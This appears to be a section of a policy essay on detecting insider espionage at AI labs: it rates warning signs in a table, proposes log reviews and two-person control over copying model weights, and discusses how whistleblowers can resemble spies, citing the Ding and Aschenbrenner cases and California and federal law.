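A lab can judge a warning sign by whether the lab can observe the sign, whether it may lawfully use it, how well the sign distinguishes spies from other employees, and how much harm a false alarm does. The answers below assume a lab in California. The third column of answers, on how well each sign distinguishes spies, is a judgement based on the cases, because nobody has measured this at a lab.

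| Sign | Visible to the lab? | Lawful to use? | Separates spies from colleagues? | Harm of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving sensitive files out of their normal place | Yes, in logs | Yes, with notice to staff | Fairly well | Low, if a reviewer first asks what the work required |
| Opening files or entering rooms outside the job | Yes, in logs and on cameras | Yes, with notice | Moderately | Low |
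| Outside job or foreign salary, denied in writing | Only if the lab asks and later finds a record | Yes, if it asks everyone in the role | Well for thieves, perhaps less well for spies | Moderate |
| Plan to join a rival | Often only on resignation | Yes, as a reason to review logs | Poorly alone | Low for a log review, high for an accusation |
| Foreign relatives and travel | Partly | Only through equal questions | Poorly | High, and it falls mainly on immigrants |
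| Debt | Sometimes, in credit reports | For certain jobs, with consent | Unknown | Moderate |
| Sudden wealth | Rarely | No access to bank records | Poorly where staff own shares | Moderate |
| Drinking or distress | Yes, to managers | Only as it affects work | Poorly | High |
| Anger or dissent | Yes | Hardly | Poorly | High, because it silences warnings |

The signs at the top concern what people did with the lab's property. A reviewer can settle most of them by asking a team leader why someone needed a file, and the employee may never need to know. The signs at the bottom concern who people are or how they feel, and no document can clear an employee of a sign such as moodiness.

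Except for bank records, the warning signs that the law bars a lab from investigating would have been of little use to it anyway.

Foreign ties deserve particular care because they feel relevant. Chhabria said in April 2025 that he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the case go to trial, and the theft was real. But a lab that looked hardest at its Chinese engineers would find most of its thieves among them, regardless of which employees stole most often, and would take this as proof that its focus was right.

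### A programme for a lab

A lab could sensibly start by limiting the number of people who can copy model weights. Most engineers need to run a model, but far fewer need the file itself. If a lab cut that group to 50 people, and they moved files as often as Google's staff did, reviewers would face about 1,650 transfers a day instead of six million. Most of those would not involve weights, and software could filter them out. Requiring two people to approve any copy would protect the weights even when nobody was under suspicion.

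Reviewers should then read this group's access logs routinely, without waiting for an allegation, and check the past several months of transfers whenever someone with sensitive access resigns. In a lab of 3,000 people where a tenth leave each year, that would mean at most about six resignation reviews a week. A review in the week Ding resigned would have found the 500 files without information from Beijing.

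Reporting a foreign approach has to be easy and free of penalty. Jinchao Wei, the sailor who recognised an approach as espionage, told a shipmate rather than a security officer. An engineer on a work visa has even more reason to stay silent, for fear of seeming compromised. The lab can promise in writing that a prompt, honest report will never count against anyone's job, pay or access, but it should tell staff that this promise doesn't bind the immigration authorities or the FBI.

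One office should receive every concern and keep a record of it, even if it comes to nothing, as the DIA did with the report on Montes. The office needs at least two trained investigators, since the CIA's inquiry into Ames stopped when its only investigator went on a training course. Someone outside the office should also check its members' access, because Ames and Nathan Laatsch both worked in offices of this kind.

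When a concern arrives, the order of work matters:

1. Record who saw what and when, leaving out opinions about character.
2. Search the logs for the relevant period and well before it.
3. Ask someone who knows the work, but is not close to the employee, whether the job explains the activity.
4. Look for a second kind of evidence that does not share a cause with the first.
5. Put specific questions to the employee, whose answers the lab can check.
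6. Limit access if the doubt remains, and take legal advice on whether to call the FBI.

Google went almost straight to the fifth step with Ding, so its investigator had nothing to check his answers against. The opposite mistake is to leave an inquiry open indefinitely. Nearly everyone who shows a sign is innocent, so the office should set a deadline for finding corroboration. If it finds none by then, it should end the inquiry, restore any access it removed and tell the employee's manager that the matter is over.

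This programme would do little to stop an engineer from leaving with research methods in their head, and those may be worth nearly as much to a rival as the model weights. It would also give a few reviewers great power over their colleagues.

### Dissent and whistleblowing

A whistleblower can look very much like a spy. Someone who believes their lab is hiding a danger may become angry, read files outside their own project, keep copies and talk to outsiders in private. Because these four warning signs have the same cause, together they are little more evidence of spying than one alone.

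The overlap has already caused disputes. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. In an interview that June, he said he had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign theft, and had received a formal warning after sharing it with board members. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for leaking. The company denied that his security concerns were the reason. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, but if his account is right, OpenAI treated an employee who was trying to keep spies out as a security problem. In June 2026, a former xAI engineer alleged that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok, according to a headline carried by Konduparty.

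In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous route for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. The last request is the most contentious for security because a lab cannot easily let each employee decide when the other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing trade secrets unnecessarily.

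The law protects only some employees who disclose company information. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, someone may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This does not cover giving documents to a journalist, and it often does not help safety researchers, because much of what worries them is legal. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and forbids retaliation against employees who report certain catastrophic dangers. It protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem must rely on more general laws.

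The office that looks for spies at a lab should not run the channel for safety complaints or be able to read it. It should never open an inquiry because an employee criticised the company, however bitterly, or record the criticism in a security file. If the office wants to investigate someone who has recently complained, an outside lawyer should first confirm that it would have investigated an employee who had not complained on the same evidence. The office should also give great weight to where copied files went, because sending files to a regulator calls for a different response from sending them to a competitor.

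Employees who complain must still go through the routine checks. If complaining exempted them, a recruited employee could use a safety complaint as cover, much as Hanssen used his supposed security demonstration. So a lab should review the logs of people with access to the weights the same way before and after they complain.

Anonymity is the hardest promise for a lab to keep, because a lab that records every document its staff open can often work out who wrote an anonymous complaint by comparing the details in it with those records. Hosting the reporting channel outside the company helps, but the employee still has to trust that nobody will search the logs to identify them, and only the company knows whether anyone has.
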